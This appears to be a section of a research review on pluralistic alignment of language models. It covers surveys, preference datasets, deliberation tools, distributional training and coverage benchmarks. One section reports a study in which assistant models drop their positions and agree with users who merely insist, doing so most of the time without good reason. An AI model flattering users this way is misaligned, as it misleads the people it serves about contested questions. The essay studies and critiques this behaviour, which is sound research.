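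A model that matches a whole population's choices can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model that swaps these figures gets the overall share right, at 50 percent, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

### What surveys, preference data and deliberation add

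Other sources have some of what debate archives lack:

| Source | Reasons for a view | Who holds it | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate archives | Many | Mostly unknown | Unreliable because of self-selection |
| Representative surveys | Usually few | Recorded traits | Good for the listed answers |
| Preference data with rater profiles | Only indirect | Recorded traits | Depends on the sample and the answers shown |
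| Organised deliberation | Participants' own | Depends on the organiser | Good only with a representative sample |

Surveys are the obvious way to measure how many people hold a view. In one Pew question about improving life for future generations, 53.8 percent of respondents called more spending on education a top priority, and 3.9 percent said it should not be done. The answers don't show whether a respondent was thinking of fairness, economic growth or their own children.

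Sorensen and colleagues used international survey questions to test what happens when developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and Americans' answers, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Both models are now old, but the test shows why a reference population matters, since a debate archive would have given the researchers nothing to compare the answers with.

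PRISM and Community Alignment record which chatbot answers people prefer and, unlike Reddit votes, link those choices to information about the people who made them. Lecture slides from Stanford University list both as data for testing steerable pluralism. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and studied how the ratings varied between demographic groups.

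Raters can only choose among the answers they see, however. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can have very diverse participants and still offer them a narrow range of opinions. To widen that range, a developer could turn arguments from a Kialo tree into candidate answers and ask a representative sample of people to rate them. Kialo would supply reasons that a chatbot might not produce, and the ratings would show who finds them convincing.

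On Polis, an online tool for organised deliberation, participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. They can't reply to them, so Polis lacks the chains of objection and reply that make Kialo valuable. The software groups people by their votes, a method that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopted. This lets an organiser see which statements people from opposing groups both accept. If anyone with the link can join, the vote proportions have the same self-selection problem as those on a debate site.

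Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a statement that a group might jointly endorse, using its members' written opinions, and revises it after they criticise it. According to Sorensen and colleagues, people preferred an earlier DeepMind model's consensus statements to any individual's own statement. Consensus statements are useful for a committee that has to act, but they can leave out what people disagree about. For example, both sides of the trophy hunting debate could sign a statement that hunts must not endanger a species, and it would not address whether killing an animal for sport is wrong. A model trained on such statements might learn to avoid the disagreements that pluralism is about.

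### Training a model on survey proportions

If surveys have the right proportions, developers can train on them directly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 1,506 questions from Pew surveys. The loss was the same kind used in pretraining. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the whole split of answers, not just the majority's choice.

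Jo measured the error with Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are. Confusing "a top priority" with "should not be done" counts as a larger error than confusing it with "important". The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions afterwards. Adjusting the model's confidence by the same factor on every question reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training, so about half of the gain may have had little to do with learning people's opinions.

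Open questions were harder. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as one asking what people read besides books. Each had answers from 100 people. On new questions, training reduced the average total variation distance only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and for 20 percent of them, none of the trained model's answers matched any human answer. Moral arguments are more like answers to these questions than like multiple-choice answers, and they are much longer. A larger model would presumably do better, but matching how often people give each moral reason looks considerably harder than matching their votes.

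Training on one topic helped with another when the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. The model trained on *Family Feud* also lost some of its creative ability. A developer with good survey data on euthanasia therefore can't assume that training on it will make the model represent opinion on animal rights, or leave its other abilities intact.

### Measuring pluralism against crowd discussions

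Few researchers have tested coverage against real people's views. In their review of the field up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that tested one of the three kinds of pluralism against a defined group of people. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those used separate lists of views for different countries or social groups. One of the four, by Fu and colleagues, arguably shouldn't count, because language models wrote its lists of views.

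The paper closest to debate data is *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which uses about 1,200 Reddit threads from AmITheAsshole and from forums on economics and politics. A language model judges which of the opinions in a thread a model's answer covers. On 100 test pairs, the judge agreed with people 80 percent of the time. Most of its errors were too lenient, accepting an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the judge is equally lenient with all of them. That may not be quite right, since a model that writes vaguely benefits more from a lenient judge.

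A peer reviewer objected that the main test gives a rare opinion the same weight as a popular one. The researchers replied that recent work on Overton pluralism usually weights opinions equally, and that they had tested popularity separately by asking models which of two opinions had received more votes. GPT-4.1 was right 77.4 percent of the time on AmITheAsshole threads, but 71.2 percent when the prompt revealed a user's belief. Reddit votes are a poor measure of public opinion, but they were the same in both conditions, so the drop shows that the user's belief affected the model's estimate of what other people think.

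*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measures coverage and proportion on the same set of human-written book reviews. Instructing models to write as different characters improved both measures more than increasing the randomness of their output did. This approach may not work for moral verdicts, since Russo and colleagues found that telling models to answer as Reddit users of a given age and gender didn't help.

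The models also covered far fewer of the reviewers' overall perspectives than of the individual topics the reviewers mentioned. Similarly, a model asked about trophy hunting might mention cruelty, conservation and local jobs in different answers, but never combine them the way a villager who dislikes the hunters but needs their money would.

All of these methods depend on how researchers group opinions, which was also a problem for PERSPECTRA. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids fixed categories by comparing a model's texts with individual human responses. This preserves more detail but doesn't produce a list of views that a developer could check an answer against.

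### Disagreement inside a conversation

Suppose a model agrees with every user about trophy hunting. If 85 of its 100 users favour a ban, it argues for the ban in 85 conversations and against it in 15. Its answers match a survey of those users, but no user hears an objection to their own view.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) treats sycophancy as the main way pluralism fails in practice. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so models trained on those ratings learn to agree with whoever is talking. The paper holds that pluralism requires three behaviours in a conversation. The model should say when a view is only one of several (scoping), name the conflict between the user's view and others (signalling), and change its position only when there is a reason to (repair).

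One test used 198 short conversations. In one, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarianism and asks the model to agree. Whatever the model replies, the user then writes, "Don't both-sides this. Just agree." Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 percent of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4 percent of a subset of 100. Coders judged that only 18.4 percent of Claude's shifts and 11.2 percent of GPT-4o's had a good reason.

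Good reasons were rare because the user's second message never contained one. In a third of the conversations, the user was also broadly right from the start. One user, for example, planned to document work outside their job description and report it to HR. Moving towards that user's view may simply have been good advice.

The paper's overall score has a more serious problem. For each conversation, it is:

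score = scoping × signalling × repair

Scoping and signalling are each 0 or 1, and repair is at most 1. The average score therefore can't be higher than the share of second replies that included scoping. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that share was 0.116, but the paper reports an average score of 0.21. Either the researchers calculated the score differently from their definition or one of the figures is wrong. The simple count of how often models moved towards the user is better evidence, but it covers two models that are well behind current ones, and Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative.

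People who define pluralism as coverage can reply that their definition already rules out the agreeable model. Sorensen and colleagues count a single response as Overton-pluralistic if it combines all the reasonable views, so a model that drops the objections when a user insists loses coverage in that conversation. Researchers can measure this loss by comparing answers before and after a user reveals a belief, as the study of Reddit discussions did. The criticism is therefore much stronger against distributional pluralism than against Overton pluralism.

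The objection still partly applies to coverage. A model could list the same six views before and after a user insists but switch its recommendation from one to another for no reason, and a test of coverage would miss the switch.

ChangeMyView could help train models to handle moral disagreement better. Deltas come with explanations, so the threads contain thousands of examples of people changing their position for a stated reason. Kialo's argument trees could supply the objections that a model should raise. Neither source would be enough alone, because people sometimes change their minds for bad reasons, and a poster who awards no delta may be principled or stubborn.

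A harder problem for Vishwarupe and colleagues is deciding which disagreements a model should bring up. Someone who wants help with a speech for a same-sex wedding probably doesn't want to hear the case against same-sex marriage, although many people would call the subject contested. The best answer is that their proposal concerns only users who assert a contested view or ask the model to endorse one. But people will disagree about what is contested and what counts as a good reason. A coder who insists on published evidence would accept fewer changes of position than one who also accepts personal experience or moral intuition. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting the results under several such standards.

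### Whose values should count

The same difficulty affects every source in the table above. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. One could go further and argue that no amount of descriptive data can settle that decision, because it is normative.

Suppose three people rate two policies for how a chatbot should discuss trophy hunting. Policy A gets 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and policy B gets 6, 5 and 5. A has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.3, but one person strongly dislikes it. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers the range of possible attitudes to this:

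overall score = (average of rating^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

The number α sets how much weight the formula gives to inequality. At 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α grows, the result approaches the lowest rating. At α = 0.5, policy A still scores higher, 5.4 to 5.3. At α = 1, where a geometric mean replaces the formula, B scores higher, 5.3 to 4.3. Asking the three people to rate the policies again, or more carefully, wouldn't reveal the right value of α.

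It also wouldn't show that these were the right three people to ask. A sample of Americans would leave out nearly everyone who lives near the hunts and depends on the income or loses livestock to lions, while a sample of those villagers would leave out most people who care about the animals from a distance. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators supply the judgments, but the managers or clients above them often decide which values take priority, so in practice the choice may not be up to either group.

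All this seems right, but data can still make the dispute much smaller. If one policy had both the higher average and the higher minimum, people who disagree about α could still agree on the policy. If the villagers and the Americans preferred the same policy, nobody would have to choose between the two groups. Data can also show that a justification depends on a factual mistake. For example, a developer might defend a fifty-fifty answer on the grounds that the public is evenly divided, when a survey finds that it is split 85 to 15.

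Developers could also ask people which rule they would accept for combining their views, but somebody would still have to decide who votes on the rule. Refusing to decide isn't neutral either, because a chatbot that already answers questions about trophy hunting gives some people's views more room than others', whether or not anyone at the company chose the proportions.
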